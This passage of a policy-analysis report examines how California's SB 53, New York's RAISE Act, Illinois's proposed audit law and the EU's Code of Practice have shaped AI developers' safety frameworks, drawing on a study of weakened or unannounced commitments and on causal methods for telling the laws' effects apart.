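The date of a match also affects what it suggests. When xAI adopted the 50-person threshold in December 2025, California's law was the only enacted one that used it. New York's governor had just signed the RAISE Act, but that version used a threshold of 100 people. By May 2026 New York had amended its law to match California's, so the same threshold could point to either state. Round numbers can also match by chance. xAI's August 2025 framework used a threshold of 100 deaths, like New York's bill at the time, but nothing else in the framework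 suggests that xAI was thinking of New York.

Companies can also pick up legal wording indirectly. METR has based successive versions of its public-domain template on the third draft of the EU's Code, then the final Code, then the final Code and SB 53. A developer that copied the latest version would have phrases from both without having responded to either in detail.

Legislators can also borrow from companies. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* claims that the principles behind voluntary standards, including the company's own, helped inform SB 53, the RAISE Act and the Code.

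### OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework

On 28 May 2026 OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* for two laws. The document is both the framework that SB 53 requires and the public summary of the fuller framework that OpenAI must write as a signatory of the EU's Code.

Even without that statement, the wording would suggest that OpenAI was answering California's law. OpenAI's definition includes risks that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. SB 53 uses the same thresholds but also counts serious injuries towards the 50, according to Skadden's *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* (2025). OpenAI also refers to "foreseeable and material" risks from the "development, storage, use, or deployment" of its models. Skadden summarises the statute in almost the same words, and a company writing its own definition would be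 unlikely to think of storage.

Other passages come from the EU. OpenAI uses the Code's four categories of risk, including harmful manipulation. It decides every six months whether to update the reports on its most capable models, with three exceptions: if a model's abilities have not materially changed, if a more capable one is due within a month, or if the model is "similarly safe or safer". METR's template has nearly the same three exceptions in the same order, and OpenAI cites the Code's appendix for the last one.

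OpenAI merged the two laws in one place by putting California's list of crimes under the Code's "loss of control" category. This suited OpenAI, which had asked Governor Newsom in August 2025 to treat signatories of the Code as compliant with California's rules.

The publication date is harder to interpret than the text. OpenAI published the document 147 days after SB 53 took effect and almost ten months after the EU's duties began, but 66 days before the AI Office could enforce them. If SB 53 had determined the timing, OpenAI would probably have published in December 2025, as Anthropic and xAI did. The EU enforcement date fits better, but a two-month gap is only weak evidence.

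The work behind the document may also predate its publication. Signatories send their full frameworks to the AI Office, and OpenAI could have sent its own months before it published a summary.

### What did OpenAI use before May?

OpenAI's existing Preparedness Framework very probably served as its SB 53 framework for the first five months. In February 2026, the watchdog group The Midas Project accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 when it released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). It was the first model OpenAI had rated a "high" cybersecurity risk. The Midas Project argued that the Preparedness Framework required extra safeguards for such a model, such as protections against deception and sabotage, and that OpenAI had apparently not put them in place.

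OpenAI replied that these safeguards were necessary only if the model could also work independently for long periods, and that this one could not. It admitted that the wording was "ambiguous" but was confident that it had complied with SB 53. Both sides were arguing about what the Preparedness Framework meant, which suggests that they regarded it as the binding document but doesn't prove that OpenAI had formally designated it as such.

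*Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) collects the safety frameworks of twelve developers, along with related documents, and lists no separate compliance framework from OpenAI before May 2026.

A company can evidently try to comply with a new law using a document that predates it. OpenAI had last updated its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, before SB 53 required a framework, and writes that it may define catastrophic risk differently from the law. California's wording first appears in OpenAI's documents in May 2026, so anyone searching for it could wrongly conclude that the company had ignored SB 53 until then.

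The February dispute may have given OpenAI a reason to write a separate document, since keeping legal promises apart from more ambitious ones may reduce a company's legal risk. OpenAI did not give this reason. OpenAI (2026) said that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" for managing the most serious risks, and that the new document applies the framework's relevant parts to specific legal duties.

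### A risk that disappeared and came back

Harmful manipulation is better evidence of the Code's influence, because OpenAI had previously removed a similar topic. The December 2023 first version of its Preparedness Framework included persuasion as one of four tracked risks. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), updated that April, tracks only three areas of capability and omits persuasion.

OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* says the company would instead handle persuasion through measures including its rules for model behavior, limits on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations into misuse. Three months later the final Code listed harmful manipulation, and in May 2026 the topic returned in OpenAI's compliance document. Since OpenAI had deliberately dropped the topic a year earlier, the Code is the most likely reason for its return. An analyst who compared only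 the 2023 and 2026 documents would have missed that the topic was dropped and then restored.

The Code seems to have changed what OpenAI wrote about manipulation more than what the company did about it. OpenAI calls its approach "exploratory" and sets no risk tiers for manipulation, though it does for the other three categories. It also writes that monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand, which is close to its April 2025 plan.

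### Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework

Anthropic's compliance framework changed in a similar way. The risks that Anthropic listed when it announced the framework in December 2025 did not include manipulation. Zhu reproduces the changelog from the July 2026 version:

| Date | Main changes |
|---|---|
| 19 December 2025 | First version |
| 2 March 2026 | Revised risk tiers in all four categories; "nascent" tiers for harmful manipulation |
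| 8 June 2026 | Revised thresholds for automated research and for new chemical or biological weapons |
| 24 July 2026 | Revised the threshold for automated research again |

California's law can't explain the tiers for manipulation, and neither can Anthropic's voluntary scaling policy. According to Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments*, the thresholds in that policy cover chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, and automated research. A topic that appears in the compliance framework but not in the voluntary policy is more likely to be there because of a law. Cyberattacks may also be there because of a law, but Anthropic could have tested for them without setting a threshold in its voluntary policy.

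xAI added manipulation on 30 June. Three signatories of the Code therefore published new material on the subject in the five months before EU enforcement began. The Future of Life Institute also credits Google DeepMind, whose parent company signed, with adding manipulation to its updated framework. This is the clearest textual sign of the Code's influence, although all three documents came well after the EU's duties had begun.

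The changelog's date for Anthropic's change is uncertain. The March entry refers to "all four" categories, so the first version may already have included manipulation, but without tiers. Zhu could not check this because Anthropic had withdrawn the three earlier versions from the portal that hosts the framework.

The later entries support Anthropic's statement that much of the framework grew out of earlier practice. In July, for example, Anthropic changed the threshold for automated research to match version 3.4 of its voluntary policy, published 16 days earlier. Some changes in a compliance document start in a company's voluntary policy, so not every change should be credited to a law.

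Anthropic also promises to publish a changelog, with justifications, within 30 days of a material update. Zhu notes that the promise follows SB 53 almost word for word, and treats the changelog as an extra that California does not require. But Zhu reports that the EU's Code requires a changelog with each update, so Anthropic may have combined the two duties. OpenAI makes the same promise.

### Tracing every commitment

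Searching for legal phrases finds only the changes a researcher thought to look for. Zhu, of the Oxford Internet Institute, instead compared whole documents. The study covers the twelve developers with a published framework, but only seven had released more than one version. Zhu traced 710 commitments across twelve pairs of consecutive versions, including about 170 that were new in the later version.

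A commitment is any statement in which a company commits itself to a practice, whether it "must" or only "may" follow it. Zhu coded each one as retained, strengthened, weakened, removed, relocated to another document or a non-binding section, or added. A change was material if it altered at least one of six things:

- the scope of the commitment
- the threshold or event that triggers it
- who has to act
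- how strong the obligation is
- what the company discloses
- what follows from a result

Google DeepMind, for example, had defined one danger level as AI progress "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x) from 2020-2024 rates". The next version referred only to "historical rates". Zhu coded this as weakened because the threshold no longer included a number, although the 2x figure had only been an example.

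Of the 306 material changes to existing commitments, 230 (75%) weakened, removed or relocated the commitment. This figure leaves out new commitments, so it doesn't show that the frameworks as a whole became weaker. If every new commitment counted as a strengthening, the share would fall to 48%. That would be too generous, because a new commitment can be trivial, and a third of the new commitments come from a single revision by Meta.

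Some of the coding rules also push the figure up. When a change weakened a commitment in one way and strengthened it in another, Zhu counted it as weakened. Without these mixed changes, the figure is 70%. Relocating a commitment to another document is also not always a loss. Until February 2026, Anthropic's scaling policy contained detailed plans for auditing its security, including independent checks. The compliance framework has a shorter statement that controls are "regularly tested and independently reviewed". This promise is vaguer, but SB 53 makes it enforceable. Only eight changes were relocations, though, and the figure without them is still 75%.

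### Changes that companies did not announce

Zhu also asked whether someone who read only the company's own account of a revision, such as a changelog or blog post, would learn about each change. Companies had published accounts for eight of the twelve pairs, and those eight contained 392 material changes, including new commitments.

Companies left 64% of these changes unannounced by the strict measure, which includes changes where the company mentioned the general subject but not what had changed or in which direction. For example, Google DeepMind announced that it had "sharpened" its danger levels. The figure is 30% by the lenient measure, which counts only changes that the company did not mention even in general terms.

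By the strict measure, companies were less open about weakening a commitment than about strengthening one, with nondisclosure rates of 70% and 52%. The rates were 33% and 30% by the lenient measure, a difference that could easily be chance. Companies apparently tend to describe weakened commitments vaguely, but they are not clearly more likely to leave them out.

Anthropic's changelog for its scaling policy never cites a law as a reason for a change. Zhu's results make that weaker evidence than it seems, because a company can't have given a reason for a change it didn't mention. Since May 2025, Anthropic has published marked-up copies showing every edit for each revision of the policy except the largest, in February 2026. By the strict measure, Anthropic did not announce 58 of that revision's 86 material changes.

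In the archive, Zhu dates version 1.1 of Meta's framework to 3 February 2025. The Future of Life Institute dated it to July 2025, which made it look like a possible response to the Code's final text. By late March, Meta had replaced the file with a text that covered fewer models, without changing the version number. If Zhu is right, version 1.1 was not a response to the final Code.

### How reliable is the coding?

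Language models did most of the coding. A Claude model helped with the first pass, and Zhu then checked 244 of the 710 commitments individually. Zhu checked a sample of 45 from the other 466, made one correction, and accepted the rest.

Three repeat runs by the same model differed from at least one of these codes for 249 commitments. Zhu re-examined them, had new instances of the model code them again without seeing the earlier answers, and settled the remaining differences. This reduced the lenient rate from 53% to 30%, but the strict rate only from 67% to 64%. The lenient rate therefore depends heavily on where a coder draws the line between a vague mention and no mention.

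Two other Claude models then coded a sample of 50. They agreed closely with Zhu on whether a change was material and which way it went, scoring 0.92 or more on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Agreement on whether the company had announced the change was only about 0.6, below the usual minimum of 0.667 for even tentative conclusions. The finding about weakened commitments is therefore more reliable than the rates of unannounced change.

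Zhu considers the lack of an independent human coder the study's most serious limitation. Models from the same family may make the same mistakes, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between people who worked separately. Anthropic, which developed the models, is also one of the companies in the study.

### Before and after 1 January 2026

Anthropic predicted that SB 53 would ensure that safety commitments "can't be abandoned quietly". Zhu's comparison of changes before and after the law took effect on 1 January 2026 doesn't support this. By the strict measure, companies left 60% of changes unannounced before that date and 67% after it.

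Zhu draws no causal conclusion, since the comparison rests on three pairs of versions before the date and five after it. The figures for each company show how little it can establish:

| Company | Unannounced before | Unannounced after |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 56% | 67% |
| Google DeepMind | 75% | 48% |
| OpenAI | 57% | No pair |
| Meta | No pair | 67% |
| Microsoft | No pair | 86% |
| Naver | No pair | 71% |
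| All | 60% | 67% |

Only Anthropic and Google DeepMind appear on both sides of the comparison, and they moved in opposite directions, so the overall rise depends partly on which companies revised their frameworks in 2026.

The EU's AI Act and SB 53 may already have been changing how companies explained revisions in the baseline documents. The later versions in the three "before" pairs date from October 2024, April 2025 and September 2025, all after the AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024. Google DeepMind published the last of them on 22 September 2025, after the EU's duties had begun to apply and a week before Newsom signed SB 53.

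The split also leaves out xAI, which published no account of its revisions. xAI made 44 material changes before 2026 and another 44 in June 2026. Counting these as unannounced raises the rates to 69% and 72% and narrows the gap from seven points to three. xAI had used the version before the June revision to declare its compliance with SB 53. The law requires a published justification within 30 days, but Zhu found no explanation for the June changes.

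The comparison is a poor test of SB 53 for two other reasons. More than a third of the changes in the "after" group come from Anthropic's scaling policy, which the company keeps separate from its SB 53 framework. The law also requires companies to give a reason for a revision but not to list the changes, so a company could comply and still score badly on Zhu's measure. Zhu proposes requiring companies to list every material change and its direction.

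### When a company cites the law

In February 2026, Microsoft changed how often it promises to discuss possible improvements to its framework, from every six months to at least every twelve. In its changelog, reproduced by Zhu, Microsoft explained that it was adjusting the schedule "to align with regulatory obligations".

Both SB 53 and the EU's Code require a yearly review, so the wording can't show which one Microsoft meant. Neither prevented Microsoft from continuing to hold reviews twice a year. The law may have led Microsoft to treat a legal minimum as sufficient, or Microsoft may have wanted fewer reviews anyway and found regulation a convenient reason.

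## How can the causes be separated when several rules ask for the same thing?

From 1 January 2027, New York and Illinois will both require frontier developers to report a critical safety incident within 72 hours. Suppose a company that has been working to California's 15-day deadline switches to 72 hours that week. The company would have switched even if only one of the two states had passed its law. The change is overdetermined, meaning that it had more than one cause and each would have been enough alone.

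The most familiar test of causation, the but-for test, fails in cases of overdetermination. Under this test, a rule caused a change only if the change would not have happened without that rule. The company would have changed its procedure without New York's rule, because Illinois's also required it, and the same is true in reverse. The test therefore counts neither rule as a cause, although the company plainly changed its procedure because of the law. It gives a sensible answer only if the analyst removes both rules at once.

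Cases where several rules ask for the same thing may become more common. CSIS counts bills in Michigan and Massachusetts as part of the same emerging consensus as the three state laws.

### Rules that would each have been enough

The legal scholar Richard Wright developed the NESS ("necessary element of a sufficient set") test for such cases in the 1980s. Under this test, a condition is a cause if it belonged to a set of actual conditions that were together enough to produce the result, and the rest of the set would not have been enough without it.

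In the example, one such set contains New York's 72-hour rule, the company's business in New York and its policy of obeying the law. Without the rule, the rest of the set would not make the company report within 72 hours, so New York's rule is a cause. Another set contains Illinois's rule and the company's business there, so that rule is also a cause. California's 15-day rule is not a cause, because any set that is enough to produce a 72-hour procedure is still enough without it.

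The conditions must also have existed when the change happened. OpenAI first published its Preparedness Framework in 2023, so SB 53 can't have caused it to do so, even though the law would have been enough to require a framework in 2026. SB 53 may be one reason OpenAI still has a framework, but that is a different outcome and needs its own test.

NESS gives only a yes or a no, so it treats a rule that changed one sentence the same as a rule that changed a whole security programme. It also depends on knowing that each rule would have been enough on its own, which is less certain than it sounds. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* that The Midas Project alleged OpenAI had committed to publishing risk assessments, including for loss of control, and had not done so. If the allegation is true, California's law was not enough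 to make OpenAI publish them, even though it penalises companies for breaking their own frameworks. If OpenAI starts publishing the assessments once a second attorney general can sue over them, the two laws may have caused the change together. An analyst who assumed that companies always obey the law would have called this case overdetermined.

### Dividing the credit

The mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a way to divide a joint result among the players in a game, and it works for laws too. The analyst imagines the rules arriving one at a time, notes how much each adds when it arrives, and averages over every possible order. For two rules, where *v* is the change that a set of rules would bring about:

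*credit for A = ½ × v(A) + ½ × [v(A and B) − v(B)]*

Suppose two rules together raise a company's score for safety practices by 20 points. The table shows three ways they might do this.

| How the rules work | A alone | B alone | Both | Credit for each | Loss if only A is repealed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each is enough | 20 | 20 | 20 | 10 | 0 |
| Each adds half | 10 | 10 | 20 | 10 | 10 |
| They work only together | 0 | 0 | 20 | 10 | 20 |

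If each rule is enough by itself, A adds 20 points when it arrives first and nothing when it arrives second, which averages 10. If the rules work only together, A adds nothing when it arrives first and 20 when it arrives second, which also averages 10. The equal shares therefore don't show whether repealing one of the laws would change nothing or undo the whole change, which is what a legislature would most want to know before a repeal. The two pending bills in the earlier cost model were closer to the bottom row, since neither was likely enough to pass to make early action worthwhile by itself.

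Shapley shares have the advantage of adding up to the whole change. Without them, officials in California and New York could each claim all 20 points, for a total of 40. But the shares depend on how many laws the analyst counts. If each of the three state laws would have been enough to cause the change on its own, California gets a third of the credit. If Michigan then passed a fourth such law, California's share would fall to a quarter, even though neither its law nor any company's conduct had changed.

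A bigger difficulty is that nobody has observed most of the combinations in the formula. To find the value for New York's law alone, an analyst has to imagine it without California's SB 53. The analyst can keep New York's present law and delete SB 53, which is the right comparison for a repeal today. Or the analyst can suppose that SB 53 never existed, which is the right comparison for a history of how the laws changed conduct. New York's governor might then have had no Californian text to copy, and the state could have ended up with no law, or with something closer to its first version, which barred some releases outright. The two comparisons would probably give different answers.

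### Tracing one company's decision

Political scientists who want to explain a single decision often use process tracing. They look for traces that one explanation would have left and its rivals would not. Bayes' rule gives a way to calculate how much each trace should raise or lower the probability of an explanation.

Suppose an analyst starts with a 30% probability that a rule caused a change. If the chance of finding a piece of evidence is *a* when the rule was the cause and *b* when it was not, then:

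*new probability = 0.3a / (0.3a + 0.7b)*

All the figures in this table are illustrative. Nobody has measured how often AI companies write such documents.

| Evidence | Chance if the rule was the cause | Chance if it was not | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A public document cites the rule | 0.9 | 0.6 | 39% |
| The public document does not cite it | 0.1 | 0.4 | 10% |
| A dated internal budget request names the rule | 0.4 | 0.05 | 77% |
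| A search of the files finds no such request | 0.6 | 0.95 | 21% |

A public citation adds only nine percentage points to the probability that the rule caused the change, because a company will usually cite a rule in its compliance document whether or not the rule changed anything. A budget request that names the rule is less likely to exist, even if the rule was the cause, but it is much stronger evidence because a manager would seldom ask for money in the name of a rule that required nothing new. The strength of the evidence depends on how many times more likely it is to exist if the rule was the cause than if it wasn't. That ratio is 1.5 for the citation and 8 for the budget request.

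If the two pieces of evidence were independent, together they would raise the probability to 84%. But such evidence is rarely independent. If the same compliance team wrote both documents, for example, the second raises the probability by less than the formula gives.

The bottom row applies only to someone who has searched the files, because an outsider can't infer anything from not having seen a budget request. Most public evidence about AI companies is of the weaker kind, such as the reference to SB 53 in xAI's December 2025 framework. The stronger kind would have to come from a lawsuit, a regulator's request or a member of staff.

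A budget request that names SB 53 makes it likely that the company acted on SB 53, but the EU's rules might have led to the same spending a month later. A better analysis would give separate probabilities to four explanations: SB 53 alone would have led to the spending, the EU's rules alone would have, either would have, or neither would have. A lawyer's memo on whether the EU's duties already covered the work might help separate the first explanation from the third. If the memo concluded that they did, but the company had no plans to pay for the work until SB 53 passed, SB 53 alone becomes the better explanation.

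### Using the differences between the laws

Overlapping laws rarely match exactly, and their differences give researchers something to compare.

The simplest method is to compare duties that appear in only one law. Matching a company's wording to a statute relies on this logic, which also works for actions. OpenAI reported the Hugging Face incident of July 2026 to the EU's AI Office, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*. The incident did not trigger the reporting rules in California's SB 53, so EU law probably did more than California law to prompt the report. The method's main flaw is that it covers only each law's peripheral duties. The central duty, to have a safety framework and follow it, appears in all of the laws, and findings about manipulation or incident deadlines provide little evidence about the effect of that duty in any one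 law.

Meta refused to sign the EU's Code, so its conduct can be compared with that of the companies that signed. If Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI all adopted a practice from the Code and Meta did not, that would suggest signing was the reason. But the AI Act binds Meta too, so the comparison can at best show the effect of signing, not of the Act itself. It also rests on a single company, and whatever made Meta refuse, such as a different view of the risks, could also explain why it behaves differently. xAI allows a slightly better comparison because it signed only the safety chapter, not the ones on copyright and transparency. Researchers could check whether its conduct moved closer to the Code on safety than on the other two subjects. This would compare the company with itself, though its attitude to the three subjects may differ.

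Comparing companies on either side of a legal threshold should be more reliable. A company with revenue of $510 million is probably much like one with $490 million, except that only the first has the heavier duties. Economists call this a regression discontinuity design, and it works well with thousands of schools or hospitals on either side of a line. The main problem here is that too few companies are near the line. The three state laws also share their thresholds, so a jump at $500 million could not be traced to one state's law. The EU's lower computing threshold is more useful for separating causes, since a developer that trains a model with between 10^25 and 10^26 operations ordinarily faces only the European rules.

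In the version of SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, that the Illinois Senate passed, a company's audit duty begins on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after it first qualifies as a large developer, whichever is later. A company whose revenue first passes $500 million in 2028 would qualify at the start of 2029 and need an auditor from about 1 April. If companies each hired their first auditor around their own start date, better models or a change in public opinion would be unlikely to explain the timing, because neither depends on when a particular company's revenue passes the threshold. Collecting enough cases could take years.

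Companies' behavior can also be compared before and after a law is delayed or cancelled. If companies stop a practice soon after a court strikes down a rule, the rule was probably keeping it going. Moses (2026), in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*, writes that a litigation task force at the US Department of Justice targets California's laws among others, while KPMG considered it unclear whether any of the three frontier AI laws would face a federal challenge. The main flaw in this comparison is that the other laws would remain. If a court struck down only SB 53, New York's framework duty would still be in force from January, so companies would probably change very little, and an observer might wrongly conclude that SB 53 had never mattered. A ruling against a duty that no other law contains would therefore be the most informative. Even then, companies may keep up a practice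 while they wait for an appeal.

### What to watch on 1 January 2027

A large developer that complies with SB 53 already does most of what New York and Illinois will require. To test whether the new laws changed its behavior, researchers can therefore use only the requirements that go beyond SB 53, and they need ones where outsiders can see compliance.

| Practice | Law | Record beforehand | Result that favours the law | Result against it |
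|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline for reporting incidents | New York and Illinois | Deadlines in frameworks and published policies | 15 days becomes 72 hours | The company already used 72 hours before the bills |
| Detail in the framework | New York | The text on each of the ten required topics | New procedures on topics where nothing else had changed | The same text in spring 2027 as in early 2026 |
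| Format of risk summaries | Illinois | The files published with each new model | Structured data from the first release of 2027 | Structured data before May 2026, or none afterwards |

The 72-hour deadline is the best of the three for separating the effects of the new laws from those of the old ones, because neither California nor the EU's Code has a general deadline of 72 hours.

The deadline is a poor way to separate New York from Illinois, because both duties start on the same day. The dates of the texts help a little. In March 2026, Governor Hochul signed the amendment containing New York's deadline. Illinois's AI bill didn't pass the Senate until May, so a company that adopted the 72-hour deadline in April was more likely responding to New York. For a change in December or January, both laws pass the NESS test and neither passes the but-for test.

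METR and Morrison Foerster disagree about whether New York's framework duty adds anything to California's. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires a large developer to describe "in detail" how it handles each topic. METR reads this as stricter than California's requirement, but Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* calls the two states' frameworks identical. If companies have not published longer or more specific frameworks by spring, that would support Morrison Foerster's reading, or it could mean that existing frameworks were already detailed enough. New York's new oversight office can also make rules, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). If the office defined "in detail" later in 2027, researchers could study a second date that did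 not coincide with Illinois's.

The Illinois Senate's text requires developers to provide their risk summaries in a machine-readable format, which New York's law does not. The text gives no later date for this duty, so it should start with the rest of the Act in January 2027. A company has little other reason to begin publishing structured data that month, so doing so would be a clear but minor sign of Illinois's influence. A company might also change nothing and argue that an ordinary PDF is machine-readable.

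The same trade-off is clearest in ownership disclosure. In general, a practice is easiest to attribute to one law when nobody else had a reason to want it. Both states will require large developers to file a disclosure statement, and in New York a privately held company must list everyone who owns at least 5% of it or did in the previous five years. No company would send the state such a list without being told to, so the law clearly causes the disclosure, but the disclosure has almost nothing to do with safety.

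Early December 2026 is already late to begin recording. Companies have known New York's final terms since March, so their current documents may reflect months of preparation. Researchers would need archived copies from before March, like those the GDPR researchers recovered. They should also save the current versions, since Anthropic has withdrawn earlier versions of its compliance framework from its portal.

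If a developer's framework did not change in January, that would be evidence against the new laws as a cause only if earlier versions were also the same, because a framework that grew in summer 2026 may reflect early preparation. Comparing against developers the law doesn't cover would help, but New York's law applies to any frontier model that a company develops, deploys or operates even partly in the state, which a large American developer could hardly avoid.

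### What to watch when audits begin in 2028

Illinois's audit requirement should provide a better test, because no other American law has one. New York's bill had a similar requirement at first, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026), but lost it during months of negotiations heavily influenced by industry. California also came close to requiring audits twice, but the governor vetoed SB 1047 and lawmakers removed the audit clause from SB 53.

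These failed proposals are useful for comparison. If companies hired auditors after Illinois enacted its law but not while the earlier proposals were pending, enactment probably prompted the hiring. If several had hired auditors in 2024 or 2025, the threat of a law might have been enough, or they might have wanted audits anyway. Anthropic's yearly outside review of its scaling policy is the known early case, so Illinois's effect would be easier to detect at developers that had no such review. The comparison is imperfect because models are more capable now than in 2024 and the pressure for outside checks has grown.

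That pressure comes partly from California. Under SB 813, a 2026 law, the state will approve independent organisations to assess AI systems for safety and risk. No developer has to use one, but Moses writes that an audit under the law will be "relevant to, but not conclusive of" liability if someone later sues the company. The criteria for approving these organisations are due by 1 May 2027, eight months before Illinois's duty begins. A company could therefore hire an auditor in autumn 2027 to prepare for Illinois's duty, to strengthen its position in a California court, or both.

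The company might also be anticipating a stricter law in California. In November 2026, the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) set out recommendations for state-set safety standards, a power to order an immediate shutdown, and compulsory independent testing at every stage of training, development and deployment. These are not yet law, but a company that expects them to become law has a reason to find outside assessors early.

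The content of an audit can help to tell these motives apart. Illinois wants to know whether the developer followed its procedures, while the Californian proposals concern the safety of the models themselves. The Illinois Senate's text lists what an auditor's report must contain:

- whether the developer has substantially complied with the framework and transparency duties
- any material departures from them, with the reasons and recommended improvements
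- a detailed assessment of internal controls, including which senior staff are responsible
- the audit's methods, staff and conflicts of interest, and the lead auditor's signature

Illinois requires the developer to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it. The auditor may not have a financial interest in the developer or accept a fee that depends on the findings. If an audit in 2027 followed these requirements, that would suggest the developer was responding to Illinois. If the audit mainly tested whether a model could help someone build a weapon, that would suggest the influence of California's plans, the EU's Code or the company's own policy.

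Before the end of April 2027, researchers should record who reviews each large developer, what the reviewer checks, how often, and how much of the result the company publishes. If most developers that had no yearly compliance audit publish their first one in 2028, in the form Illinois requires, there will be a strong case that the law caused the change. Evidence that they had signed contracts for such audits before the Senate passed the bill in May 2026 would weaken that case. A federal law could also make the cause harder to identify, because the Senate's text allows developers to comply by following federal rules that Illinois designates as equivalent on matters including audits.

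It is harder to tell whether audits make companies keep their promises. The first reports will show how often developers departed from their frameworks in 2028, but nobody will have comparable figures for 2027. Illinois could ask auditors to look back a year, which would make a fall in departures between the first audit and the second easier to interpret. Even then, a fall could mean that companies were following their frameworks more closely or that they had rewritten them to promise less, so researchers should count promises as well as departures.

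### What regulators could collect

State officials will hold better evidence than outsiders can get. SB 53's public records exemption covers incident reports, assessments of risk from internal use, and reports by employees, according to its text on Counsel Stack. New York and Illinois have similar exemptions. The agencies would have to analyze the records themselves or let researchers see them in confidence.

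In *Trust but Verify*, a November report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) argue that SB 53's main purpose is to generate evidence for later policy. They identify choices California still has to make, such as how detailed frameworks should be and how officials should sort information about incidents. They also call for stronger model evaluations and for the government to receive enough information on serious incidents.

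This evidence would mostly be about the risks of AI rather than the effects of the law, but the state could collect evidence on both at once. Singer also helped write the 2025 report that SB 53 draws on, and two other members of the writing group now work for Anthropic and for the California agency that receives the incident reports. These ties make Singer and colleagues' report a better guide to how officials may apply the law than to whether it works.

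AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a comparison of the three state laws by John Bailey of the American Enterprise Institute, considers compulsory transparency the right starting point because AI changes faster than detailed rules can. If legislators agree, companies will continue to write much of their own standard, and regulators will need to know what that standard was at each date. The three laws are similar enough for the states to use one form. For each new or changed practice, it might ask for:

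- the date on which the practice began, with a document from that time
- the date on which managers approved the money or staff for it
- every law, pledge, contract or incident that those documents give as a reason
- the previous version of the practice, including any that the company never published

Dated documents are better evidence of why a company made a change than its later explanation, which is easier to adjust. For example, a developer that wants lighter rules has reason to blame a law for its costs.

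New York has the easiest way to ask companies about their practices. From January, a large developer needs a current disclosure statement to operate a frontier model in the state, and the statute requires the statement to contain "all the information required by the office". The office could use the statement to get a record of each company's practices on the day the law takes effect. A company might object that the statute goes on to list only names, addresses, owners and contacts, but the office could try to settle the point with a rule.

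Regulators would have to make sure the evidence survives. *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws* (LaRoche, 2026) points out that the state laws require developers to report incidents but do not specify what evidence they must keep. Without logs and internal messages, an investigator may be unable to tell whether a company found an incident quickly because of a new procedure or by luck. Some limited duties to keep records do exist. New York requires a developer to keep anything it redacts from a published document for five years, and the Code requires signatories to keep their incident records for at least five years.

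California's incident reports could also help measure the effect of the New York and Illinois laws. Throughout 2026 the state's Office of Emergency Services has received reports under a 15-day deadline. In 2027 the same companies will have to report the same kinds of incident to New York and Illinois within 72 hours. If reports to California start to arrive within 72 hours although its deadline has not changed, the new laws would be the obvious reason. The office would need only the dates on which developers discovered and reported each incident.

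There may be too few cases, because the definition of a critical safety incident is narrow and mostly requires injury or worse. Publication will also be slow, since New York's annual reports begin in 2028 and the Illinois Senate's text sets a deadline of 1 January 2029 for that state's first report. With only about a dozen developers, officials may have to protect the companies' identities by leaving out the dates, which a study of cause and effect would need.
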